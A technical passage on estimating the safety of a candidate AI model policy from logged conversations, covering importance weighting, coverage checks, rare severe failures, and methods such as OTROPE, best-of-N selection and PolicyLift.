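The published lower bound on the error cannot hold with the same constant for every $q$. When all weights are 1, ordinary sampling achieves an error of about $D/\sqrt{qn}$, which is below that bound if $q$ is small enough. The proof compares two distributions with slightly different failure rates, using an approximation that works when the rates are close to one half. For rates close to $q$, the same argument gives a bound of order $D\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]/(qn)}$, so tail estimation is hard, but less hard than the published bound implies.

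Huang and colleagues tested their estimators in two simulated environments with up to 200 steps. In Cliffwalk, an agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping over the edge, and at every step it has a 5% chance of slipping towards the cliff. In the other environment, a controller chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and loses points when blood glucose is too high or too low. The logging policies mixed the target policy with random actions.

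The doubly robust estimators had lower errors than those based on weights alone in both environments, although the model alone sometimes did better with very little data. In Cliffwalk, counting from the worst outcome gave much more accurate estimates of average cost and of CVaR for the worst quarter of outcomes than counting from the mildest.

The model alone predicted the mild end of the cost distribution well and the severe end poorly. The test used a grid with 48 squares and four possible moves, where the researchers could build the model by counting what followed each move. A developer would need a comparable model of how people respond to an assistant, and would have very few severe failures to learn it from.

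## Why logged text rarely covers what a new model would say

So far, the assistant's action has mostly been one of three modes. But replacing the model or adding an instruction to its system prompt changes the wording of nearly every reply, so the action becomes the whole text of the reply. Each word then changes the importance weight, and even a huge log may contain almost nothing that the new model would have written.

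### The weight of a whole reply

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. The probability of a reply $y$ with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_L$ is the product of the probabilities at each step, so its weight is also a product:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

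where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. To calculate the numerator, the developer feeds the recorded reply to the candidate model and reads off the probability it gives each recorded token. Engineers call this teacher forcing.

Small differences in token probabilities compound over the length of a reply. If the candidate gives each token of a 500-token reply a probability 1% higher than the logging policy did, the weight is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. If each probability is 1% lower, the weight is about 1/152.

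### How many records it takes to find a useful one

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the candidate is from the logging policy. It is the average logarithm of the weight over replies that the candidate would write:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is zero if the policies are identical, and it adds up over tokens, so 500 tokens averaging 0.01 nats each total 5 nats.

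A typical reply from the candidate has a weight of around $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, as long as the logarithms of the weights stay fairly close to their average. Such replies must be rare in the log, because weights are never negative and average at most 1 under the logging policy, so at most a fraction $1/c$ of logged replies can have a weight of $c$ or more. The developer therefore needs roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ records for each one that resembles the candidate's typical output. Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis proved a general version of this rule.

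| Divergence per token | Records per useful one, 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 3 | 150 | 22,000 |
| 0.03 nats | 20 | 3.3 million | 11 trillion |
| 0.05 nats | 150 | 72 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |

These divergences are small. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two equally likely words at every token. A candidate that picks the first word 57% of the time diverges from it by about 0.01 nats per token, and one that picks it 66% of the time diverges by about 0.05.

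At a divergence of 0.01 nats per token and 500 tokens per reply, a log of one million replies contains about 6,700 useful ones. If the candidate fails severely in 1 reply in 10,000, the expected number of failures among them is 0.67. For a conversation with five such replies, the divergence is 25 nats, so it would take 72 billion conversations to find a useful one.

Even this rule underestimates the variance of the estimate, which depends on the average squared weight. That average is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ and can be far higher. In the two-word example at 0.01 nats, $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 150 but the average squared weight is about 16,000, so one million records are about as informative as 60 unweighted ones.

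Long replies are a problem only if the differences between the candidate and the logging policy add up over the reply. Suppose a candidate always adds a standard warning that the logging policy included in one reply in 50, and otherwise writes as before. The divergence is log 50 regardless of the reply's length, and the developer needs 50 records for each useful one. But a new model or a general instruction to be careful usually changes the wording throughout, so the divergence grows with length.

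### Replies the logging policy could never write

Some replies have a propensity of exactly zero, so collecting more data will not add them to the log. The clearest case is greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most likely token. Each context then has only one possible reply, and the log provides no information about a candidate that would have worded that reply differently.

Companies often sample tokens at random but exclude the unlikely ones, for example by keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. This also removes support, because the logging policy can never produce a reply that uses an excluded token at that step. If the candidate puts 0.5% of its probability at each step on tokens that the logging policy excluded, about 92% of its 500-token replies will contain at least one of them.

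New tools also reduce coverage. If the candidate can search the web and the logging policy could not, no logged action includes a search, and few logged replies will resemble an answer based on search results.

### Replies it could write but almost never did

If the propensity is tiny but above zero, more data would eventually help, but in a log of realistic size it can look just like zero. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which each reply is a list of five numbers and the new policy's replies lie eight standard deviations away from the old policy's. The simulation used the exact probabilities and 1,000 records. The true average weight was 1, but the sample average was below 0.0006 in 95% of 200 runs.

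A weighted estimate of the failure rate will then usually be close to zero. The doubly robust estimator doesn't solve this, because its correction shrinks with the weights and leaves the outcome model's predictions almost unchanged. Self-normalisation forces the weights to average 1, which hides the low average that would otherwise reveal the problem.

### Probabilities that are wrong

Even when the logged text covers what the new model would say, the developer needs very accurate token probabilities. Suppose the two policies are identical, but each token's probability ratio has an independent random error of about 5%. Over 500 tokens, these errors reduce the effective sample size from 100% of the log to about 29%.

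Systematic errors are worse. Suppose the software excluded unlikely tokens, and the remaining ones made up 97% of the probability at each step. The software then rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, so the true propensities are higher than the model's raw probabilities. A log that stores the raw values understates the propensity of a 500-token reply by a factor of about 4 million.

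Differences between programs can also cause errors. Companies often generate replies with a program built for speed and calculate probabilities with another built for training. The two may round numbers differently, add them in a different order or split the text into different tokens. Saving the propensity when the assistant replies gives the right denominator, but the numerator still comes from teacher forcing.

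Landesberg and Narayan measured the total effect of such errors using a benchmark policy that differed from the logging policy only in its random seed. Every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample size was only 26% of the log. They suspect mismatched tokens, rounding errors and a hosting service that does not always return the same probabilities for the same text. They also dropped 39 of their 5,000 prompts because some probabilities were missing or failed their checks.

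A developer can run the same test by scoring the log with the model that wrote it, using teacher forcing. If many weights are far from 1, the weights for a different model will be unreliable too. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) avoids free text by restricting a language model to 25 coded treatments, so that their probabilities can be calculated exactly.

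### Why a healthy sample size did not help

Landesberg and Narayan found effective sample sizes below 1% for the three policies that differed from the logging policy. Stabilising the weights raised all three above 80%.

| Policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | After stabilising | Coverage of the policy's typical replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with a different seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
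| Changed system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Changing the system prompt is the closest case to what a cautious developer might try. The model was the same, but with the raw weights applied, the logged records held only about as much information as 30 unweighted records.

Stabilising replaces the raw weights with weights that depend only on the grader's score. It fits one curve that rises with the score and another that falls. It then mixes the two curves and a constant weight of 1 in the proportions that give the least variable estimate, and rescales the resulting weights to average 1.

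Landesberg and Narayan expected stabilising the weights to fix the estimates, but the resulting estimates ranked only 47% of pairs of policies correctly, slightly worse than guessing. With self-normalised raw weights, the figure was 38%. Generating new replies from each policy and grading them ranked 94% of pairs correctly, and adding the weighted log to the new replies did not improve on that.

The high effective sample sizes help to explain the failure. At an effective sample size of 95%, the weights have a standard deviation of only about 0.22, so most are close to 1 and the estimate is close to the plain average of the log. That average describes the logging policy, regardless of which candidate the developer wants to evaluate. Stabilising still reduced the typical error by 84% in a comparison that left out the unhelpful policy, because the other policies were similar in quality to the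 logging policy. An estimate close to the logging policy's average was therefore never far wrong, but it could not show which policy was better.

### A limit on precision

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error of weighted estimates. Let $T$ be a set of contexts and replies that the candidate often produces. A fraction $\alpha$ of the candidate's conversations fall in $T$, compared with a fraction $\beta$ of the logging policy's. Suppose also that severity still varies once the context and reply are fixed, for example because users react differently, and that its variance within $T$ is at least $\sigma^2$. The variance of one weighted record is then at least

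$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S \mid x,y)\right] \ge \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[w^2\,\mathbf{1}_T\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_T$ is 1 inside $T$ and 0 outside. The average of $w\,\mathbf{1}_T$ under the logging policy is $\alpha$, because weighting turns it into the candidate's share. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\alpha^2 = \left(\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,\mathbf{1}_T]\right)^2 \le \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[w^2\,\mathbf{1}_T\right].$$

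Combining the two inequalities and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\text{standard error} \ge \frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}.$$

The full version multiplies the right-hand side by $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their replies within $T$.

To turn this into a check, Landesberg and Narayan score each reply by its average negative log-probability per token under the candidate, so less likely replies score higher. They define typical replies as the lowest-scoring 90% of the candidate's own output, so $\alpha$ is 0.9. Coverage is the share of logged replies that score at or below that cutoff, which estimates $\beta$. Coverage was between 19% and 49% for the policies that differed from the logging policy. They advise against relying on the log if coverage is below 70%. An exact copy of the logging policy should have coverage of about 90%, so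 the copied policy's 79.6% is another sign that the probabilities are unreliable.

Coverage alone explains little of the problem. For the larger model, $0.9/\sqrt{0.19}$ is about 2, but Landesberg and Narayan report that poor overlap multiplied the standard error by 24. Most of that increase must come from mismatch within the typical region. The changed prompt had much better coverage than the larger model, but poor overlap multiplied its standard error by 61. At the recommended threshold of 70%, coverage alone raises the limit by only 8%. Landesberg and Narayan set that threshold for evaluations with about 5,000 records meant to detect differences of 0.02 in average quality, so it is a rule of thumb for that setting.

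A log can also pass the check when it has almost no overlap with what the candidate would write. Suppose the logging policy used greedy decoding and the candidate is the same model with random sampling. The candidate would assign high probability to the logged tokens, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, and coverage could be close to 100%. But the log has only one reply for each context, and the candidate could write many others.

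The limit falls to zero if the grader always gives the same text the same severity. The proof uses the exact weights, so the limit does not apply to stabilised weights, which vary much less but introduce bias.

Landesberg and Narayan also ran a simulation with exact probabilities, which separates the effect of poor overlap from that of errors in the weights. They generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. For medium and large differences between the policies, coverage fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400 tokens, and the error of the weighted estimate grew 20- to 50-fold. For the smallest difference, coverage stayed above 70% beyond 100 tokens. Estimates from newly generated sequences had an error of about 0.01 throughout. Accurate probabilities therefore don't solve the problem on their own, although the simulated tokens were independent of one another,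 unlike those in real text.

### Why rare failures are harder still

The failures that matter most are the ones a new model would introduce, and the old model, which produced the logs, was least likely to write them. Suppose the two models behave alike except in how often they give two kinds of dangerous advice. The old model gives the first kind in 1 in 10,000 conversations and the second in 1 in a billion. The new model gives the first kind half as often, but gives the second in 1 in 5,000 conversations.

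| Per million conversations | Old kind of failure | New kind of failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 100 | 0.001 | 100 |
| Candidate, true rate | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Candidate, usual estimate from one million records | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The candidate is 2.5 times as dangerous as the policy it would replace, but 999 out of 1,000 such logs would make it look twice as safe. In the remaining log, a single record of the new failure would have a weight of 200,000 and raise the estimated failure rate to about 1 in 5. The estimate is therefore badly wrong in every log, even though it is correct on average across all possible logs.

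The usual checks would not reveal the problem. Nearly every weight is close to 1, so the effective sample size is almost 100% of the log. Coverage is also very high, because it measures the share of typical replies and the new failure affects only 0.02% of replies. The weights would add up to 999,800 instead of one million, but a developer could not detect such a small shortfall with real text, where weights vary by many orders of magnitude.

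Stabilising the weights makes this worse, because it shrinks the weights of the records that matter most. With the smooth shrinkage that Metelli and colleagues propose, at $c$ = 0.01, the one record of the new failure would count as about 100 records instead of 200,000. The log rarely contains any evidence about the new failure, and when it does, shrinkage would remove nearly all of it.

Weighting whole texts can also miss an old failure that the candidate still has. If the candidate gives the same dangerous advice in different words, the logged reply gets a weight close to zero, so its harm adds almost nothing to the estimate even though users would still receive the advice.

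### Reweighting by meaning

Xiang and colleagues handle differences in wording by comparing replies by meaning. Their method, OTROPE, needs no token probabilities. It uses old replies that people have scored, new unscored replies from the candidate, and a cheap grader that can score both. OTROPE therefore requires running the candidate offline to generate the new replies.

An embedding model turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. OTROPE then weights the old replies so that, as a group, they resemble the new ones as closely as possible. It measures resemblance by optimal transport, the least total distance that weight must be moved to make one group match the other.

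Minimising this distance alone means assigning each new reply to its nearest old reply and weighting each old reply by the share of new replies assigned to it. In practice, Xiang and colleagues smooth the assignment to make it easier to compute.

Let $z_i$ be an old context and reply with human score $s_i$, let $\tilde z_j$ be one of $N$ new ones, and let $g$ be the cheap grader's score. The estimated average is

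$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\big(s_i - g(z_i)\big), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The first part is the grader's average score for the new replies. The second part corrects that average using the grader's errors on old replies with similar meanings.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often people would prefer a new model's reply to one from a pool of opposing models. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the scored replies came from Koala-13B, a much weaker model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they came from three Llama and Qwen models. The cheap grade for each comparison came from a vote of five small language models.

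| Average error in the estimated win rate | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights alone | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| Doubly robust estimator | 0.130 | 0.093 | 0.125 |
| Cheap grader, corrected by its unweighted average error | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.122 |
| OTROPE | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.088 |
| One large grader, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 |

The token probabilities were unavailable, so the first two methods used weights estimated by a classifier. OTROPE had the smallest error for all three models. Its estimate for GPT-4 was off by only about 3 percentage points, even though all the human scores were for Koala.

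Most of this accuracy depends on combining the transport weights with the grader. In a test with a mixture of Claude and human replies as the target, the error was 0.258 with the weights alone, 0.296 with the grader alone, and 0.066 with both.

The quality of the embedding also matters. The main experiments compressed it to 128 numbers. When Xiang and colleagues compressed it to 64, the error for GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 0.013 to 0.106, almost the same as the 0.108 from the unweighted correction.

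Coverage can also remain poor when replies are compared by meaning. Xiang and colleagues compared each new reply's distance to the nearest old reply with its distance to the nearest other new reply. The two distances were about equal for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. For Claude, the nearest old reply was nearly six times as far away as the nearest other new reply, which is consistent with the larger error.

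The guaranteed accuracy improves very slowly with more human scores. The rate depends on the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary, which Xiang and colleagues estimate at 24 to 29. With 24 directions, halving the part of the error limit that depends on human scores would take about 17 million times as many scores. They also prove a better guarantee for a grader whose error is small on every reply, but a grader that misses one rare kind of severe failure would not meet that condition.

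OTROPE estimates averages, and its experiments covered single replies rather than long exchanges. A developer could use the same weights to estimate the share of replies above each severity level, but the main experiments used at most 1,600 human scores. If a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 replies, a sample of that size would contain 0.16 such failures on average.

### When one digit makes the harm

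The proof that OTROPE approaches the right answer assumes that the grader makes similar errors on texts with similar meanings. Suppose an assistant tells an adult to take two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol up to four times a day, which is a normal maximum dose. If the reply says eight tablets instead of two, the daily total is 16 grams, which can cause fatal liver damage. The two replies differ by one number and will probably have nearly the same embedding, but their severities are 0 and 100.

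If the grader detects the digit and scores both replies correctly, there is no error to correct and the estimate is right. But if it scores both replies 0, its error is 0 on one and 100 on the other, even though the two texts are almost identical.

Suppose people scored 1,000 old replies. Ten were about paracetamol, and one of those gave the wrong dose. The candidate writes 2,000 new replies, including 20 about paracetamol. If the embedding doesn't distinguish the doses, about two of those 20 will be matched to the old reply with the wrong dose. That reply gets a weight of 2/2,000, which adds 0.1 points to the estimated average severity.

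| What the candidate does | True contribution to average severity | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Never gives the wrong dose | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gives the wrong dose in one paracetamol reply in ten | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gives the wrong dose in every paracetamol reply | 1 | 0.1 |

The estimate is the same in all three cases because it reuses the old model's rate of mistakes that the grader missed, so it would not show whether the new model had fixed the dosing error or made it ten times as common.

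## Restricting the choice to policies the logs can judge

Logged text covers little of what a new model would write, so a developer who has only logs may do better to consider fewer candidate policies. If every candidate stays close to the old policy, the importance weights have an upper limit that the developer can calculate before looking at outcomes. This restriction rules out a new model or a general rewording of replies. The developer can still choose among a few modes, prompts or models, hand over risky conversations, send the best of several drafts, or use some types of reply more often.

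### What a limit on the weights guarantees

If no weight exceeds $B$, the candidate takes any action in any context at most $B$ times as often as the logging policy did, so no kind of failure can become more than $B$ times as common. In the earlier example of a new model giving a new kind of dangerous advice, the rate rose from 1 in a billion to 1 in 5,000, a factor of 200,000. With $B = 16$, it could have risen to at most 16 in a billion.

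A similar limit applies to CVaR. In CVaR's worst-case formula, an imaginary opponent makes some conversations up to $1/q$ times as common. The candidate may already have made them $B$ times as common, so the combined factor is at most $B/q$, and

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(\text{candidate}) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_{q/B}(\text{logging policy}).$$

With $B = 16$, the candidate's CVaR at 1% can't exceed the old policy's CVaR at 0.0625%. This limit is crude, and a weighted estimate usually says more. Replacing each weight by $B$ in the earlier variance formula for weighted CVaR gives

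$$\text{standard error} \le D\sqrt{\frac{B}{qn}}.$$

The table applies this to one million records and a severity scale from 0 to 100.

| Candidate policy | Largest weight | Standard error of CVaR, q = 1%, at most | q = 0.1%, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five prompts, each with propensity 0.2 | 5 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Cautious mode, propensity 0.08 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Best of 16 drafts | 16 | 4.0 | 13 |
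| Types of reply with propensity of at least 0.03 | 33 | 5.8 | 18 |
| Handover of flagged conversations, propensity 0.02 | 50 | 7.1 | 22 |

Estimates can still be wrong when the weights have a limit. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested rules for deciding whom to treat under a fixed budget, using simulated logs in which every action had a propensity of at least 2%, so no weight could exceed 50. Accuracy depended much more on how often the logging policy took the candidate's action in the same context than on how random the logging policy was overall. As the two policies favoured increasingly different actions, the median effective sample size fell from 56% of the log to 19%. At the least random setting, the failure rate of plain weighting rose from 8% of test cases to 32%.

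Replacing the exact propensities with estimates did more damage. When Li did this, the failure rate of plain weighting rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, while doubly robust estimates hardly changed. With a poor propensity model, a high effective sample size even indicated a bad estimate. Limiting the weights therefore doesn't remove the need to record the propensities.

### Choosing among modes, prompts or models

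If the system picks one of $K$ options with equal probability, the largest weight is $K$ and each option gets about $n/K$ records. Suppose there are one million conversations and severe failures occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000. With five options, each option has about 200,000 records and 20 expected failures. With 1,000 options, each has about 1,000 records and 0.1 expected failures.

The options can be prompts, meaning instructions that the system adds before the model replies. Let $a$ be the prompt, $y$ the text of the reply and $p(y \mid x, a)$ the probability that the model writes that text. If the model itself stays the same, the weight is

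$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)\,p(y \mid x,a)}{\mu(a \mid x)\,p(y \mid x,a)} = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}.$$

The probability of the text cancels, so the length of the reply doesn't matter and the developer needs no token probabilities. A system prompt that the company has already assigned at random is therefore easy to evaluate, but evaluating a newly written one involves all the problems of comparing whole texts.

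Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, studied this choice with 1,000 prompts. A fixed language model, Mistral-7B, wrote film descriptions for particular users, and a second model, which the researchers trained on real film ratings, simulated each user's response. The log had 50,000 records, an average of 50 per prompt. That is too few to learn much about each prompt separately, so the researchers used the fact that different prompts often lead to similar sentences.

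The method compares how often the candidate and the logging policy produce sentences close to the logged one, so a response to one sentence counts as evidence about every prompt that tends to produce something similar. In the film task, the method improved the descriptions about five times as much as the alternatives on average. In a separate simulation with 1,000 options, it did better with 500 records than the alternatives with 8,000.

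The result depends on how close two sentences must be to count as similar. A wide definition keeps the weights small but groups together sentences that users may like to different degrees. Kiyohara and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variance and bias. The bias may be harmless for film descriptions, but for medical advice it brings back the problem of the paracetamol doses. For rare severe failures, a developer should prefer a few prompts and the plain weight.

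They also consider prompts safer to adjust than the model, because changing the prompt doesn't risk removing the safety training. But a prompt can still cause harm, for example by telling a model to be more agreeable.

The options can also be whole models. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that picks a model for each request from a fixed pool and receives a score combining quality, cost and operational penalties. The company can add a model to the pool between evaluation periods, but older logs contain no records of it. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) trains a router only on the outcomes of the models it chose, although the benchmark data contain scores for all of them. A company would have only the chosen models' outcomes in its own logs. To reduce rare severe failures, the score would need to include severity.

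### Handing over only the flagged conversations

A filter leaves most traffic unchanged. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of conversations as risky, and the candidate policy hands these over to a person and treats all others as before. In the log of one million conversations, the system had handed over a random 2%.

| Records | Number | Weight for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 950,000 | 1 |
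| Flagged and handed over | 1,000 | 50 |
| Flagged and not handed over | 49,000 | 0 |

The effective sample size is

$$\frac{(950{,}000 + 1{,}000 \times 50)^2}{950{,}000 + 1{,}000 \times 50^2} \approx 290{,}000,$$

compared with 20,000 for handing over every conversation. As in the earlier example of medical handovers, the large effective sample size is misleading, because only 1,000 records show what happens to flagged conversations after a handover.

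Suppose the log contains 100 severe failures, 80 in flagged conversations that the system did not hand over and 20 in unflagged ones. The weighted estimate for the filter is then 20 failures per million. Those 20 failures each have a weight of 1, so their number is fairly reliable, with a standard error of about 4.5. It is much less certain that the filter would prevent the other 80. A handover can also fail, for example if nobody is free to answer and the user gives up.

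By the rule of three, 1,000 handovers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the 50,000 flagged conversations in every million would produce 150 failures, more than the old policy's total of 100. If every failure has severity 100, CVaR at $q$ = 0.1% is 10 for the old policy. The estimate for the filter is 2, but its upper limit is about 17, even ignoring the uncertainty about the unflagged failures. If handovers made no difference at all, there would still be a one in five chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 handovers. The developer would need about 1,840 flagged handovers without a failure to rule out that possibility with 95% confidence.

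The same calculation applies to a filter that refuses to answer, but the developer needs records of random refusals. Without them, the log still gives a good estimate of the failures the filter would miss, because unflagged conversations keep a weight of 1. The developer would need another source of evidence about the harm of refusing.

If the filter judges the drafted reply instead of the user's message, the system has to write a draft and run the filter before it makes the random choice. Otherwise nobody can tell which of the 20,000 handovers the filter would have flagged.

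Such a filter could also discard a flagged draft and ask the old model for another. If the filter flags a share $f$ of the model's drafts for a given prompt, each unflagged reply becomes $1/(1-f)$ times as common, which is its weight. At $f$ = 5%, the weight is about 1.05, and the 20 missed failures per million become about 21. The developer can estimate this without random handovers. But for some prompts the filter may flag almost all of the old model's drafts. At $f$ = 99%, the weight is 100, so those prompts still need a handover.

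### Sending the best of several drafts

In best-of-N selection, the old model writes $N$ drafts, a scoring model rates them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Let $F$ be the share of the old model's replies to the same prompt that score lower than a given reply. That reply wins if the other $N-1$ drafts all score lower, which has probability $F^{N-1}$, and it could be any of the $N$ drafts. If no two replies have the same score, its weight is therefore

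$$w = N F^{N-1} \le N.$$

The limit does not depend on the length of the reply. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 4.5 nats for $N$ = 256. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples where the true divergence levels off as $N$ grows, while this bound keeps rising.

The average squared weight is also at most $N^2/(2N-1)$, which follows from a more general bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). For large $N$ this bound is about $N/2$, so the effective sample size is at least roughly $2n/N$.

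Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, estimated these weights without any token probabilities. They generated 512 answers to each of 3,973 school mathematics problems, treated one answer per problem as the logged one and revealed only whether that answer was correct. They estimated its weight by ranking it among the other answers by score. The experiment covered three language models and two scoring models.

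| Number of drafts | Effective sample size in the experiment | Prediction from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,973 | 3,973 |
| 256 | about 25 | 31 |
| 512 | about 10 | 16 |

At $N$ = 256, the 95% confidence intervals from the doubly robust estimator contained the true accuracy in only 75–90% of repetitions, depending on the models. The intervals from plain weighting had coverage closer to 95%, but were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide.

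As the number of drafts $N$ increased, the winning draft's score kept rising, but in some cases accuracy peaked and then fell. For one pair of models, the highest-scoring of 256 drafts was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a single draft. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore suggest increasing $N$ only if a lower confidence limit on the improvement is above zero. For that pair, this rule reduced the share of repetitions in which the doubly robust estimates led to a harmful choice from 73% to 14%.

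The effect on rare severe failures depends on whether the scoring model gives them low scores. With $N$ = 16, a reply with a median score has a weight of about 0.0005, so dangerous replies with average or low scores almost disappear. A dangerous reply with a top score becomes 16 times as common. Suppose 95 of the old policy's 100 failures per million have low scores, but the other five are confident, well-written mistakes that score higher than everything else. Best-of-16 removes the 95 but increases the other five to 80 per million. The total falls by only a fifth, and the estimate depends on five records.

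### Setting the limit directly

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with an old policy known to be safe and a new one whose safety is uncertain. They then choose a limit $\beta$ on the ratio of any reply's probability under the deployed policy to its probability under the old one. When the assistant runs, a program samples replies and rejects some so that the rest respect the limit. Raising $\beta$ moves the deployed policy from nearly the old policy to nearly the new one.

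To choose $\beta$, they estimate the loss by reweighting data from the old policy. They start with the most cautious value and raise it as long as the estimated loss stays within a tolerance that the user sets. Adjusting for the limited data gives a guarantee about the expected loss, which is the failure rate if the loss is 1 for a severe failure and 0 otherwise. The guarantee does not cover CVaR when severity has several levels.

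For a language assistant, inaccurate token probabilities are again a problem when calculating the ratio for a whole reply. The limit may also exclude most of what the developer wanted from the new model. At a divergence of 5 nats, a typical reply from the new policy is about 150 times as likely under that policy as under the old one, so a limit of 50 would hold back many ordinary replies along with the dangerous ones.

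### Choosing a type of reply

A developer can also sort replies into a few broad types, such as "asks a question first" or "gives advice with a warning", and change how often the assistant uses each. The logs probably contain many replies in which the assistant asks a question first, even though a particular sentence may never appear in them.

Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, propose a method of this kind called PolicyLift, which works in three stages:

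1. A neural network sorts the logged replies into eight types. Its training favours types that help to predict the outcome, appear in similar contexts and are all reasonably common.
2. A second model predicts the average outcome of each type in each context. The policy picks the best type among those that the old system would have used with a probability of at least 3%.
3. When a user writes, the old system generates replies until one belongs to the chosen type, and the user receives that reply.

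The third stage keeps the estimated value valid. Let $c$ be the type of reply $y$, and let $\mu_C(c \mid x)$ and $\pi_C(c \mid x)$ be the probabilities of that type under the old and new policies. Because the old system still writes the text, the new policy produces $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_C(c \mid x)\,\frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\mu_C(c \mid x)}.$$

Dividing by $\mu(y \mid x)$ gives a weight of $\pi_C(c \mid x)/\mu_C(c \mid x)$, which is the same for every reply of that type and at most 1/0.03, or about 33. Within each type, users receive the same mixture of replies as before, so the type's average outcome in the log still applies. If another model wrote the replies, it might write better or worse replies of the same type, and the log would provide no evidence about them.

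One simulation, in which the exact reply mattered a great deal, compared four ways of producing replies of the types a policy had chosen. The policy's choices were the same in each case. Resampling from the old system raised the average outcome by 0.62, while the other three methods lowered it by 2.0 to 2.2.

Resampling takes time, so in practice the system has to stop at some point. In the film benchmark Kiyohara and colleagues created, PolicyLift allowed 20 attempts before sending an ordinary reply. For a type with a probability of 3%, all 20 attempts fail 54% of the time, so users would often not get the type the policy had chosen.

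PolicyLift still raised the average outcome on that benchmark from 0.103 to 0.236. A method that predicted the outcome of each prompt reached 0.227, and a version of Kiyohara and colleagues' method reached 0.268 but varied much more between runs. Both of these methods used information about the prompts that PolicyLift did not have. PolicyLift also improved on the old policy in a purely numerical simulation and in a test with headlines a language model had written for real articles. All three tests used simulated outcomes, and none involved severe harm.

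PolicyLift compares types by their average outcome, which can hide rare severe failures. Suppose reassuring replies have severity 100 in 1 in 1,000 cases and are otherwise harmless, while replies with a warning cause irritation of severity 1 in 1 in 5 cases. The average severities are 0.1 and 0.2, so a policy that minimises the average would choose reassurance. At $q$ = 0.1%, however, the CVaR is 100 for reassurance and 1 for warnings.

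A developer could fix this part by estimating the whole distribution of severity for each type, since the weights are valid for any function of severity. But choosing a type can't make the replies within it safer, because the method preserves the old mixture within each type. Schweisthal and colleagues list this as a limitation. Types trained to predict average outcomes are also unlikely to separate 1 dangerous reply in 1,000 from the other 999. A developer who can already recognise the dangerous replies could put them in their own type and design the policy to avoid it, but this amounts to the filter that discards flagged drafts.

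### Coarse choices in a health coach

The health coach that Ozolcer and Bae studied made two such choices at each turn. It could search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and it could reply concisely or in detail, which gave eight combinations. The language model stayed the same, and the weight was the product of the ratios for the two choices.

Ozolcer and Bae's log contained 280 rated turns. They reduced any weight above 50 to 50, which affected at most 0.29% of weights. Like the smooth shrinkage described earlier, this clipping can make a candidate look safer than it is. Restricting the policy instead avoids that error. One of their candidates was partly restricted in this way. It always used a tool, but chose among the tools in the same proportions as the logged coach.

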